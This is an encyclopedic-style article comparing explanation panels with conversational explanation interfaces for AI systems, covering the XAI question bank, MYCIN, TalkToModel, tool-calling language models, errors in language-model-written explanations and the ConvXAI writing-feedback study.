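# Conversational and menu-based explanation interfaces for AI systems

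## What explanation panels and explanation conversations are

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people who use them or are affected by them. Researchers have produced hundreds of techniques for this, and open-source toolkits now let ordinary product teams use many of them. A product that offers several explanations needs a way for people to find them. An *explanation panel* is an area of the screen that offers explanations through visible buttons, tabs or collapsible sections; a panel that consists mainly of charts is a dashboard. A *conversational explanation interface* delivers explanations in a dialogue, where the user asks questions and the system answers and may suggest what to look at next. Both can provide the same explanations, so comparing them is mainly a matter of comparing how users ask for explanations.

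### One refused loan

Suppose a person applies for a loan of 140,000, earns 3,000 a month and has no credit history on file. The bank's model uses eleven facts about each applicant and gives this application a score of 0.19. Approval requires 0.5, so the bank refuses, and the applicant wants to know why. The figures are fictitious, but the task is common in research. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) uses it in an experiment with 306 people, partly because most laypeople already have some idea of how lending works.

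The bank could answer with a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the gap between the model's average score and this applicant's score among the features. If the average is 0.69, the gap is −0.50. The missing credit history might account for −0.38 of it, the loan size for −0.11 and the income for −0.05, while the other eight features together raise the score by 0.04.

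A *counterfactual explanation* names a change in the input that would change the prediction, and most methods look for the smallest such change. In this case, the explanation might be that the model would have approved the same application if the file had contained a credit history. The bank could also show similar examples, such as earlier applicants with nearly the same profile whom the model refused, or one whom it approved. It could report the model's confidence in this refusal, which is 81 per cent.

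A global feature plot describes the whole model. The usual kind, a partial dependence plot, shows the average score the model would give if one feature had the same value in every application in the data, for each possible value of that feature. The applicant would see a curve that falls as loans get larger, but nothing about their own refusal.

None of these is wrong, and none does the work of the others. An applicant who has seen only the attribution knows that the missing credit history weighed most, but the −0.11 beside the loan amount gives no hint of whether borrowing less would help. To find that out, someone has to lower the loan to 100,000 and run the model again. (Suppose the score comes back as 0.27: still a refusal.)

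### The question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, turned this mismatch into a catalogue, the XAI question bank. They described each need for explanation as a question that a user might ask, worked out from the technical literature which explanation methods could answer which questions, and then took the list to 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM. Six of its nine categories concern the model's reasoning. In the loan case they come out like this:

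- *Why* did the model refuse this application? A feature attribution answers this, and similar refused cases can back it up.
- *Why not* an approval? The applicant has a particular other outcome in mind, so the answer has to contrast the two.
- *How to be that*: what would have to change for the model to approve? This calls for a counterfactual.
- *How to still be this*: how far could the facts change without changing the outcome? An approved applicant might ask it before borrowing a little more.
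- *What if* the loan were 100,000? The user proposes the change and the system reruns the model.
- *How* does the model judge applications in general? Here the global plot is the right answer.

The other three categories cover the training data, the meaning of the output and the model's performance. But an answer can fit the right category and still not be useful. One of the IBM practitioners said that nobody states how sure they are as a percentage, and called a confidence figure "a stupid and hard to use metric".

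The list's nine categories covered 124 of the 170 questions that the practitioners said their own users had asked or might ask. Liao and her co-authors set aside 22 of the other 46 as specific to one product and grouped the rest into five further forms. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) added 11 questions that the bank lacked and that came up repeatedly while people interacted with an AI system. The bank is therefore a good checklist for designers, but it does not include everything people will want to know.

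People also differ in how much they ask. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know about a planned system for predicting events such as unplanned hospital admissions. They collected 54 questions, between three and twelve from each person. The person who asked twelve had worked extensively with AI, and the team noticed that experience with AI affected both the number and the breadth of people's questions. Nine interviews are too few to establish a rule, but the observation suggests a problem for any interface that waits for questions, because people who don't know what to ask may be the ones who most need an explanation.

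### From everything at once to free conversation

When five or ten explanations are available, designs differ in how much of the choice they leave to the user and how much to the system. Liao, Gruen and Miller take an old argument from social science for leaving this choice to conversation. When people explain things to each other, they pick one or two causes from many, fit the choice to what the listener already believes, and learn from the listener's next question what is still unclear. A fixed display cannot do this, but a panel lets users choose for themselves, so the system does not have to infer what they meant.

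The simplest design shows all the explanations at once. The applicant doesn't have to ask for anything, but must take in a chart of attributions, a counterfactual, some earlier cases and one or two curves together. That can raise *cognitive load*, the demand that a task and its interface place on a person's limited working memory. Collapsible sections and tabs reduce what is on the screen through *gradual disclosure*, showing a little first and more on request while the labels stay visible.

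A chat may not even have labels for the available explanations. An applicant facing an empty text box can't tell that the system could produce a counterfactual, or what to type to get one. This is a problem of *discoverability*, meaning how easily users find out which explanations exist and how to request them. *Guided chat* largely avoids it because the user picks each turn from options that the system offers. In He and colleagues' version, the user first chooses one of three topics (the model's advice, the advice for an altered application, or the general effect of one feature), then picks a specific question, reads the explanation and repeats the process. *Free-text chat* lets users type questions in their own words. Older systems match each question to a fixed list of request types. Chat that runs on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, can handle much looser wording.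 The model chooses an explanation method, runs it and writes a reply based on the result.

Designs also differ in who can start or redirect the exchange. Under *mixed initiative*, either the user or the system can do so. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a chat assistant that explains automated feedback on scientific writing. In their paper, *ConvXAI*, they argue that mixed initiative matters most for users who have no clear goal and do not know where to begin.

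| Design | Visible before asking | Who can start | How the user makes a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Every explanation in full | The system, by displaying it all | No request needed |
| Collapsible sections | A heading for each explanation | The user | Click on a heading |
| Tabs | Tab names and one open explanation | The user | Click on a tab |
| Guided chat | The options for the current turn | Usually the system | Pick a button or menu item |
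| Free-text chat | A text box, sometimes with sample questions | The user; also the system under mixed initiative | Type a question that fits a known request type |
| Chat run by a large language model | A text box, sometimes with sample questions | The user; also the system under mixed initiative | Type a question in any wording |

Real products combine features from different rows, and researchers' labels for their designs can mislead. The "dashboard" in the loan experiment by He and colleagues is a row of tabs that shows one explanation at a time. Shen and colleagues tested their chat against a panel of collapsible sections. The basic "conversational" interface in the loan experiment has only buttons, drop-down menus and boxes for new feature values, so users can't type questions freely. The ConvXAI chat accepts typed questions and also has buttons.

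A finding that conversation beats panels, or the reverse, is hard to interpret without knowing which row of the table each interface belongs to. In the loan experiment, the tabs and the guided chat gave access to the same five explanation methods, and users mostly clicked in both, but the chat led them through the choices in sequence. A difference between those two groups would be evidence about sequence and framing, and hardly any evidence about asking questions in one's own words. The experiment also included a chat built on GPT-4, in which users could type freely but the wording of the answers changed too, so it is hard to attribute a result to either change.

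### Who counts as a non-expert

Liao, Gruen and Miller list AI knowledge and domain knowledge as separate traits of a user, and a user can have one without the other. A loan officer with twenty years in the job may never have seen an attribution chart, while a data scientist who reads such charts with ease may have no idea which reasons for a refusal a bank would find plausible. A loan applicant will often lack both kinds of knowledge.

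For explanation interfaces, "non-expert" normally means someone without AI knowledge, however much they know about the subject matter. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* follows this usage and counts both subject-matter experts and lay users as end-users. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 77.5 per cent of participants reported no background in machine learning. Results from such a group may not apply to loan officers, who could immediately reject a strange reason without understanding how the software arrived at it.

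### From WHY and HOW to "explainability as a dialogue"

The choice between fixed commands and typed questions is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infectious diseases, asked the physician questions and applied if-then rules to the answers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the MYCIN project, the program's explanations grew out of a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team had the rules translated into English, and Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY and gets the rule that uses this fact to determine the organism's category. A second WHY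 moves one step up the chain of reasoning and explains why the program is trying to determine the category. HOW moves down the chain. When the physician uses it to ask how the program established a stain result, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the earlier question.

MYCIN also had a typed-question facility, with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns. Scott and colleagues explain why it had both commands and typed questions. A few simple commands can cover what the program is doing right now, but it may be hard to find commands that are easy to learn and still cover everything a user could ask about its knowledge. They also wanted novices to be able to get explanations without spending a long time learning how to request them, which is a concern about discoverability. The typed facility had no memory of earlier questions, so users had to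 spell out what they meant every time. It had "no sense of dialogue", according to the retrospective.

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, describe a system that recorded what each explanation was for, how it had planned the text and what it had assumed about the user, then used that record to interpret the next question. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, argue that a system must handle follow-up questions and have another way of explaining when the first one fails. They base this on naturally occurring advice sessions, in which people often do not understand the adviser's explanation and ask again. *Generating Interactive Explanations* describes a system from the same period that let users interrupt a long explanation and then resumed it.

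Much of this work on dialogue did not rely on typing. In *Pointing* (Moore and Swartout, 1990), users pointed at the part of an explanation they wanted to ask about, so the program did not need to solve the hard problem of working out what a typed phrase referred to. The patient-education system in *Dynamic Generation of Follow up Question Menus* (Mittal and Moore, 1995) combined menus with dialogue well before experiments compared the two. Users clicked on a piece of the text to open a menu of further questions about it.

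A set of interviews contributed a lot to the current interest in conversational explanations. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers who worked with financial models, including models for loan approval, for half an hour each. When asked what explanations should offer, 24 of the 26 wanted some form of interactive dialogue before the interviewers raised the idea, and 25 rated full conversations with the model as important. Twenty-four participants disliked having no indication of how accurate an explanation was, a problem that adding a chat interface does not fix by itself.

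All 26 participants already used SHAP or LIME, another attribution method, in their work, and 11 understood the technical details of LIME. They were describing a system they hoped for but had not tried, and they were comparing it with one-off output from code that they found cumbersome to write and debug. The interviewers asked whether they would prefer a single explanation or a dialogue, and did not offer a well-made panel as a choice. The interviews are strong evidence that such people want to follow up on an explanation, but they only weakly suggest that a chat is needed to do it. A smaller majority, 17 of the 26, wanted the system to decide which explanation to run, so that a user would never have to ask for a method by name.

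## How a user's question is turned into an explanation

A system that picks the explanation itself has to turn the user's request into a call, which names an explanation method and supplies the details that method needs. For example, if a loan officer viewing a refused application wants to know, "What would have to change for this loan to be approved?", the system should run a counterfactual method on that applicant, with approval as the target. The four main ways to produce the call are a button, an intent classifier, a parser, and a language model that can call explanation tools.

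### A button

When users ask a question by pressing a button, the designer has already chosen the explanation method that answers it. In the guided chat that He and colleagues tested, users can select a question about the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would switch the prediction. Selecting it runs a counterfactual method called MACE on the open application and displays the change as text. A tab in their dashboard runs the same method, and neither interface needs further input from the user.

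The system can't misread a click, but problems arise from the designer's list of which method answers which question. He et al. match six question-bank categories to five methods, with some overlap. For "how to be that", they list both MACE, which finds a change, and the what-if tool, which tests a change the user has already thought of, so the officer has to know the difference. A question without a button gets no answer, although the officer can at least see that there is no button for it.

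### An intent classifier

A system has to classify a typed question before answering it. In ConvXAI, the writing assistant by Shen and colleagues, a language-understanding module sorts each question into one of eleven categories, using hand-written rules and a small language model trained for the task. The categories are "others" and ten *intents*, which are types of request the system can serve, such as feature attribution, similar examples, prediction confidence and counterfactuals.

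Each intent triggers one explainer. All ten explainers share one programming interface, so the rest of the system can call any of them in the same way and pass settings, such as how many similar examples to fetch. A third module inserts the result into a template, a prewritten reply with gaps for the values, and can add a picture such as a heatmap. A state tracker records which intents have come up in the conversation and which settings the user has chosen. The system would match the officer's question to the counterfactual intent and reply with a prewritten sentence, with "credit history" filling the gap.

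The tracker lets users leave details out of their questions. ConvXAI labels each sentence of a paper's abstract by its role, and in one example it suggests that a sentence labelled "purpose" should give background instead. The user asks how confident the model is (about 0.95), then how to get a different label, without saying which. The system takes "background" from its earlier suggestion and rewrites the sentence to match. When she then asks for similar published sentences, she gets three "purpose" sentences because the system matches the current label by default. She has to type "2 + background" to get two background sentences. Shen and colleagues expected such wrong guesses, so the replies end with a hint about what the user can adjust.

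The error specific to this route is choosing the wrong intent. If the classifier mistakes the officer's question for a "why" question, the system replies that the missing credit history lowered the score by 0.38, which is true but doesn't answer what the officer asked. Intent categories also leave out details. "What would have to change if she still needs the full 140,000?" has the same intent as the original question, but the correct call must hold the loan amount fixed, and the category label alone doesn't include that constraint.

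### A parser

TalkToModel replaces the list of categories with a small query language. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* that a classifier could never have a category for every combination of operation, feature and number. Their language has 24 operations that can be nested. If the refused application is number 27, the officer's question becomes roughly `cfe(filter(data, id, 27, =), 1)`, which keeps only application 27, then finds one counterfactual for the opposite outcome. The same operations can express a question about every applicant over thirty, or about what the model would predict if all of them borrowed 10,000 less.

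A language model translates the user's question into a query, and it needs examples to learn from. Slack and colleagues wrote a starting set of questions and matching queries, with blanks for feature names and values. For each new dataset, the program fills in the blanks, which typically yields 20,000 to 40,000 pairs, and trains a model called T5 on them. As T5 writes a query, the program uses guided decoding, which sets the probability of every ungrammatical next token to zero. This guarantees that the query will run, but not that it matches the question. Even a question that the query language can't express, such as "Has a manager looked at this file?", is turned into a valid query, and the user gets the answer to that query instead.

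The team tested how often the translation is right by writing 50 question-and-query pairs for each of three datasets, asking crowdworkers to rephrase every question eight times, and discarding poor rewrites. The best version of T5 produced exactly the intended query for 63.5 per cent of the 200 questions about German credit data, 66.4 per cent of those about criminal reoffending and 76.8 per cent of those about diabetes. On credit questions whose query had a structure absent from the training pairs, its accuracy was 44.6 per cent. A baseline that reused the query from the most similar training question scored 16.5 per cent on the credit data.

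Exact match is a strict test, since two different queries can sometimes give the same answer. Even so, the system turned more than a third of the loan questions into a query other than the intended one. In the team's later user trial on the diabetes data, the conversational part failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 requests. That is hard to reconcile with a 76.8 per cent parsing rate, unless people in the trial asked easier questions or the count leaves out requests that the system misread but still answered.

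Once the query exists, ordinary code runs it. Counterfactuals come from DiCE, a method that looks for several varied ones. For a "why" question the system must still choose between attribution methods, and it does so by testing them. It computes attributions with SHAP and with four settings of LIME, then adds random noise to the features that each one ranks highest and records how far the prediction moves. The score for an attribution is

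Σₖ (1/N) Σₙ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ mₖ)|

where f(x) is the model's output for the applicant, εₙ is one of N = 10,000 draws of noise, and mₖ restricts the noise to the top k features. The outer sum runs from k = 1 to half the number of features. A higher score means that the features ranked at the top really do move the prediction, so the user gets the attribution with the highest score without having to know that there were five candidates. Templates then turn the result into text, typically in under two seconds.

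Two later systems, InterroLang and LLMCheckup, apply the same approach to models that process text. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) reports that InterroLang worked best with a small language model adapted to the task, while LLMCheckup worked best with the larger Llama 2 and a few examples in the prompt. CoXQL is a benchmark for this translation step. It covers 31 operations, seven of which need several details, or slots, and includes 112 test questions that the team wrote by hand.

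Reusing the query of the most similar stored question scored 44 per cent. The best result, 94 per cent, came from Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, using a procedure that prompts the model for the operation, then for its details, and checks the output against a template. Without the template check, the same model scored 68 per cent, so the check accounted for most of the gain.

The models still had the most trouble with slots. Wang and colleagues compared models and procedures on "Top 3 important features for id 3!", and none got the whole query right. Guided decoding tended to get the number right but to name an attribution method the user hadn't asked for. The two-step procedure usually got the method right but sometimes dropped the number. The benchmark also leaves out questions that combine several operations, so real conversations may be harder than the 94 per cent suggests.

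### A language model that calls tools

Recent systems mostly skip the special query language. The designer gives a general language model a list of functions, with a description of each and the inputs it requires. The model reads the user's message and outputs a function's name and input values. Ordinary code then runs that function. For the officer, the list would contain a counterfactual function that takes an application number, and the model would return that function's name and "27".

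*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to explain forecasts of a building's energy use. Moving it to a heart-disease dataset required new function descriptions but no training. The language model must also fill in a field describing in plain words what it is about to do, so users can spot a misreading. The functions run on the operator's own server, and the language model's provider receives the question, the function list and, optionally, a summary of the output.

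In tests that each used 20 functions and 100 requests, four inexpensive language models produced exactly the right call or calls between 74 and 94 per cent of the time. Krjutškov and colleagues compare the 94 per cent with 76.8 per cent for TalkToModel. That comparison favours the newer system, because 76.8 is TalkToModel's result on its best dataset and the test questions differ. People had rephrased TalkToModel's questions, whereas language models wrote 80 of the 100 requests in each newer test and the team then corrected them. The differences between the four models are better evidence, because changing only the language model moved accuracy by as much as 20 points on the same requests.

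*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses the example of a bank customer who asks for a higher credit card limit. A language model interprets the customer's question and picks a method, fixed code computes the explanation, and the language model then words the reply. Xuan and colleagues use fixed code for the computation to reduce the risk of fabricated explanations. The system can also point out when a question goes beyond what the displayed explanation can support.

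The risk is easy to see with a counterfactual, because the only way to find out what the bank's model would output for a changed application is to run it. Arithmetic on the attribution can mislead because SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of features. For example, adding the 0.38 for the missing credit history back to the applicant's score of 0.19 gives 0.57, which looks like an approval, but the sum need not equal the model's score after the change. A language model answering on its own could state 0.57 confidently, and the officer could not tell it from a computed result.

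Language models are unreliable even when explaining their own predictions. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) asked a language model to make predictions on 20 small datasets and state the rule it was using. The stated rules often didn't match the predictions. A language model has even less basis for explaining someone else's model, which it has never run.

Tool calling removes this problem only when the model actually calls a function. A general language model can also reply without calling one, and is most likely to do so when no function covers the question. A parser forces such a question into the nearest valid query, while a classifier can put it under "others". Designers of a tool-calling system have to explicitly instruct it to say that it has no method for the question, and then test whether it does.

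### "And if she earned more?"

The officer reads the counterfactual and types, "And if she earned more?" The officer hasn't specified who "she" is or how much more she would earn. If the officer has just tried a smaller loan of 100,000, it is also unclear whether the question assumes that loan or the original one. Suppose an income of 4,000 a month gives a score of 0.22 with the original loan and 0.30 with the smaller one. Both scores lead to refusal, but a reply that gives either one without stating the loan amount will mislead the officer.

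The problem hardly arises in a panel, because the applicant's profile is on the screen, the loan box shows 140,000 or 100,000, and the officer types 4,000 into the income box. A conversational system has to recover the same facts from earlier turns.

TalkToModel has two operations for referring back to earlier turns. One fetches the last filter, here application 27, and the other fetches the last thing the user asked for. If the last filter was a reference to an earlier one, the lookup continues back until it reaches an actual filter. The follow-up then becomes a query that takes the previous applicant, raises the income and predicts again. The system still needs to know how much to raise the income, and asking the officer is safer than guessing.

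Tool-calling systems pass the conversation history to the language model. In one of Krjutškov and colleagues' test items, the user asks to see record 38 and then types, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The correct response is two calls, one for a prediction and one for counterfactuals, both with 38 as the record number.

Suppose that, before the follow-up, the officer had asked to see a similar applicant whom the model approved, application 58. If the tracker now holds 58, the system raises the income of someone who already qualifies and reports an approval with a score of 0.83. That prediction is correct for application 58, so no later step raises an error. The officer then tells the refused applicant that a pay rise would get her approved.

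The best protection against a system picking the wrong person or group is a reply that names its subject. TalkToModel's templates routinely open with phrases such as "On data with age greater than 30.0". An officer who reads "For application 58" can object if that is the wrong application. The plain-words field in the energy system serves the same purpose before the calculation runs. It is hard to say how often systems make this mistake, because an exact-match test counts it together with every other kind of wrong query.

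### Errors in the wording

Even when the system runs the right method on the right applicant, the language model that writes the reply can distort the result. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured this distortion in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They gave five language models a person's profile and the three most important SHAP features behind an unfavourable decision, and asked for an explanation addressed to that person. They used a separate language model to extract the claims in each explanation, which they compared with the input. In a manual check of 100 extractions, 94 were fully correct. The results below are for 100 loan applicants predicted to be bad risks.

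| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

The models mostly copied the facts correctly, but the weaker ones made mistakes about whether a fact had helped or hurt the applicant. Across all four datasets in the study, 86 per cent of these mistakes presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, which sounds wrong, and GPT-4o mini never reported it correctly.

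Sometimes all three of the top features had counted towards a favourable decision, so the language models had to explain an unfavourable one without any feature that accounted for it. Two of the models then invented a weakness, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class.

These errors affect some groups more than others. In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in that range, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. Hiding the employee's sex from GPT-4o mini would not have fixed this, because the years of experience triggered the error.

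It helps to check an explanation before the user sees it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model reads each explanation and lists the rank, direction and value that the explanation gives for every feature. Simple code compares the list with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for rewriting. Using code for the comparison is sensible because *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that language models are worse at verifying numbers than at judging broader qualities of a text.

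He and Martens deliberately started with the worst of four runs by an older model. The checker flagged 31 of that run's 100 explanations as unfaithful, but only 3 of the 20 about credit. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the checking and the rewriting, it flagged 30 of the same 100 explanations at first and 3 after the final round. Some flags were false alarms, usually because a word such as "slightly" or "minor" left the order of importance unclear. Adding another agent to make the prose flow better undid most of the gain, leaving 25 to 28 explanations still unfaithful. One cause was advice to make a feature's effect match common sense.

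Both studies concern attributions, so their error rates don't carry over directly to the officer's counterfactual. A counterfactual gives the language model fewer facts to get wrong, but reversing the direction of a change would do more harm than in an attribution, because the applicant may act on it. Templates avoid the problem because they don't use a language model to word the explanation, but their text is stiffer.

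Checking and rewriting also take time, as does every other call to a language model. The GPT-4 version of He and colleagues' loan chat made an average of 13 such calls per task. People using it spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 52 for the guided chat and 34 for the tabs. Those totals include typing and reading, so they don't measure how long people waited for replies.

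## The ConvXAI experiment on writing feedback

In 2023, Shen and colleagues put the same ten types of explanation into a chat, ConvXAI, and a panel of collapsible sections, SelectXAI. Researchers used both to work on the abstract of a paper, and most of them preferred the chat. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, cite the study as evidence that conversational explanations are more effective for understanding a model. It is an early result, from a system with template-written answers, and language-model systems have since replaced that design. (An unrelated system by Malandri and colleagues, also from 2023, has the same name.)

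### The feedback that needed explaining

Both interfaces explain the output of two writing models. The first model labels each sentence of an abstract as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Shen and colleagues trained it on more than 10,000 abstracts from COVID-19 research, and it labels 74.5 per cent of sentences correctly. A program then compares the order of the labels with five typical patterns from the conference where the author hopes to publish, and comments on sentences that depart from the closest pattern. The abstract's structure score starts at 5 and drops by half a point for each comment.

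The other model, trained on 9,935 abstracts from three computer science conferences, gives each sentence a style score from 1 to 5 based on the probability it assigns to the sentence. A high score therefore means that the sentence resembles published ones, not necessarily that it is well written.

### Seven people and too many buttons

Before building the final chat, the team tested a prototype with seven people: an assistant professor, two doctoral students, a master's student and three scientists or engineers from industry. The prototype chat had buttons for eight types of explanation, and people could also type questions. A researcher played the AI agent.

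The participants liked having several kinds of explanation, but the number of options often overwhelmed them. One spent so long working out what each explanation meant that they forgot what they wanted to write.

Shen and colleagues drew four requirements from these sessions and from linguistic research on conversation. The system should offer many types of explanation, but begin with an overview and give details on request. It should have mixed initiative and recommend next steps. It should handle follow-up requests in context, so that a user who dislikes a proposed rewrite can ask for similar published sentences without describing the situation again. And it should let users control settings such as the number of words to highlight, with a default for people who don't want to choose.

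These seven people were already using a chat, so the finding is evidence against long lists of options in any interface, not panels in particular. Designers could also meet most of the requirements in a panel by opening it with a summary, recommending a section to read first and adding a box for choosing the number of examples.

The final version added two more types of explanation, including a tutorial that explains a comment and recommends ways to resolve it.

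### One sentence, two interfaces

Shen and colleagues illustrate the chat with an invented doctoral student, Gloria, who is preparing a paper for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. She submits her abstract and gets a list of comments, including the suggestion from the earlier example that her third sentence should describe background instead of purpose.

She first asks what data and what kind of model the system uses. She decides to trust it after learning that it uses state-of-the-art language models and five years of CHI abstracts. That is a weak reason for trust, because she still doesn't know how often the labels are right, and the model that labelled her sentence was trained on papers about COVID-19.

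Gloria then asks which words led the system to label the sentence as a purpose. A feature attribution picks out "examine", "paper", "conversational", "xai", "scientific" and "writing". When she asks how to turn it into a background sentence, GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrites it. The new version drops the opening "in this paper, we examine" and ends with "is yet to be explored". She revises her sentence, resubmits the abstract, and the comment disappears.

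The two answers work well in that order. Four of the six words name Gloria's topic, and the rewrite removes the phrase that contains the other two. But the counterfactual explanation here is also finished text, which she could paste into her abstract without understanding anything about the model. Heavy use of counterfactuals is therefore poor evidence that people want to understand the feedback.

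When a user opens a comment, the chat offers an explanation of it, followed by buttons for a few types of explanation that might help the user resolve it. When a sentence has the wrong label, the tutorial recommends either a rewrite with the new label or high-scoring published sentences that have that label.

In SelectXAI, Gloria would select the sentence and press one button to generate all ten types of explanation at once, each with its own button to show or hide it. These would also include an attribution and a rewrite, but she would have to find them herself, and the panel would not recommend where to start.

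### Task 1: trying both interfaces

Thirteen people with research writing experience tried both interfaces in a 90-minute session. None had used ConvXAI before, so each first watched a demonstration of the two systems. Seven started with the chat and six with the panel, and all but one worked on their own abstract. Afterwards they rated both interfaces on five-point scales. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a gap between the ratings at least as large as the one observed if the choice of interface made no difference.

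| What participants rated | Chat | Panel | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding why their writing got this feedback | 4.07 | 3.69 | 0.036 |
| Help with improving their writing | 4.00 | 3.53 | 0.019 |
| Getting explanations easily and naturally | 4.00 | 3.30 | 0.008 |
| Having enough explanations | 4.23 | 3.31 | 0.007 |
| Knowing how to inquire about a sentence | 4.23 | 3.77 | 0.001 |
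| Control over the explanations | 4.08 | 3.46 | 0.014 |

Nine of the 13 participants preferred the chat for improving their writing. Nine also found the panel overwhelming and complained that they had to click through all the buttons before they realised that every section was about the same sentence. One participant went through every explanation in the panel, including some that didn't interest them.

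In the chat, people could go straight to the explanations they wanted. Nine had clear favourites. Six of them relied mainly on counterfactuals, five on similar examples and three on attributions, with some overlap. One person described checking the model's confidence first, then ignoring the comment if confidence was low and asking for a rewrite if it was high. Another said the chat slowed them down and gave them time to think about what they wanted explained.

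The average rating of 4.00 for help with writing is less reliable than it seems, because most participants were judging help they had not used. Only three of the 13 edited their abstracts, and all three resolved the comment they were working on. The other ten had little incentive to revise text they had already published.

### Task 2: rewriting other people's abstracts

Eight of the 13 participants came back for a second task, so the paper's summary counts them twice in its "21 users". Shen and colleagues put these eight into four pairs by research field. Both members of a pair rewrote the same two abstracts, from recent preprints. One member used the chat for one abstract and the panel for the other, and their partner did the reverse.

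The team chose only papers for which the writing models' labels and scores were correct. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out the wrong labels that real users would often see, since the labelling model is wrong about a quarter of the time.

| Average per abstract | Original | After the panel | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions for new feedback | – | 5.38 | 10.75 |
| Edit distance from the original | – | 39.75 | 56.88 |
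| Grammarly score, out of 100 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| Style model, out of 5 | below 3 | 3.05 | 3.18 |
| Structure model, out of 5 | 4.19 | 4.75 | 4.31 |
| Editor's rating of quality, out of 10 | 6.5 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Editor's rating of structure, out of 10 | 6.5 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

People submitted their text twice as often with the chat (p = 0.0045) and changed more of it, as measured by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps that separate two versions. The chat versions scored slightly higher on both Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, and the built-in style model. Participants rated the chat a full point higher out of five for overall writing, structure and quality.

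The panel did better on structure, although the team's discussion highlights only the two scores on which the chat did better. Each comment lowers the score by half a point, so the averages imply that the eight original abstracts had 13 structure comments in total. The chat versions still had 11, and the panel versions had four. Participants made 86 submissions with the chat and 43 with the panel, so some of the extra activity may have been trial and error. Yet they rated the chat higher for improving structure, at 4.38 against 3.38. Eight people are too few to conclude that the panel is better for improving structure, but the result is a good reason not to treat ratings of usefulness as a measure of an interface's results.

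The professional editor who scored the abstracts saw no gain in quality from either interface, and no human judge found that the chat led to better abstracts than the panel did. The editor's ratings barely correlated with the writing models' scores (−0.03 for quality and −0.12 for structure). Perhaps the models' scores measure the wrong things, in which case neither interface could have helped much, because writers would have been getting good explanations of bad comments. Or perhaps one editor can't reliably judge abstracts from several research fields, a limitation that Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

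### What people asked for

Session videos show 11 people making 95 requests to the chat in task 1, and eight people making 92 in task 2. Similar examples were the most popular type in task 1, and people's second choices were spread across the other types. In task 2, seven of the eight participants used counterfactuals more than any other type, and requests for general information about the data and the model nearly disappeared. One participant said that rewrites were best when time was short, but that published examples taught them more about writing.

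Tutorial requests fell as well. The tutorial was among the two most requested types for eight of the 11 people in task 1 and for three of the eight in task 2. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that people were becoming more proficient, which is probably true, but the task had also changed. People with a text to rewrite mostly want rewrites, and have less time for questions about how a system works than people exploring it with an abstract they don't intend to change.

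The share of requests in which people changed a setting, such as the target label or the number of examples, rose from 22 to 40 per cent, even though only three of the ten types had any settings. Part of that rise may reflect the disappearance of questions about data and models, which had no settings to change.

### Was it the conversation?

Shen and colleagues conclude that the chat reduced cognitive load, based on what people said in interviews and while thinking aloud. They did not use a workload questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, in which people rate the demands of a task on six scales, or time how long it took to find an answer. Nine complaints are good evidence that this particular panel was tiresome, but they don't establish that the chat took less effort overall, since people also have to decide what to ask and type it. The participant who liked being slowed down was describing a benefit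 that requires effort.

Besides lacking conversation, the panel made no suggestions, did not accept follow-up questions and gave users less control over settings than the chat did. All 13 participants customised explanations in the chat, and some called this the most important feature.

Customisation probably explains the largest gap in the ratings. The chat scored 4.23 and the panel 3.31 for having enough types of explanation, although both had the same ten, and the team attributes the difference partly to customisation. But a panel could offer the same settings with a number box and a menu of labels. To isolate the effect of conversation, the team needed to test a panel with those settings or a chat without them.

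*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* comes closer to that test. In this 2026 study, a chat and a dashboard used the same heart-disease model and offered the same attributions, counterfactuals and what-if analysis. Neither task accuracy nor ratings clearly favored one interface. With only five participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it is mainly useful as an example of how to set up the comparison. The much larger loan experiment by He and colleagues also kept the explanation methods constant.

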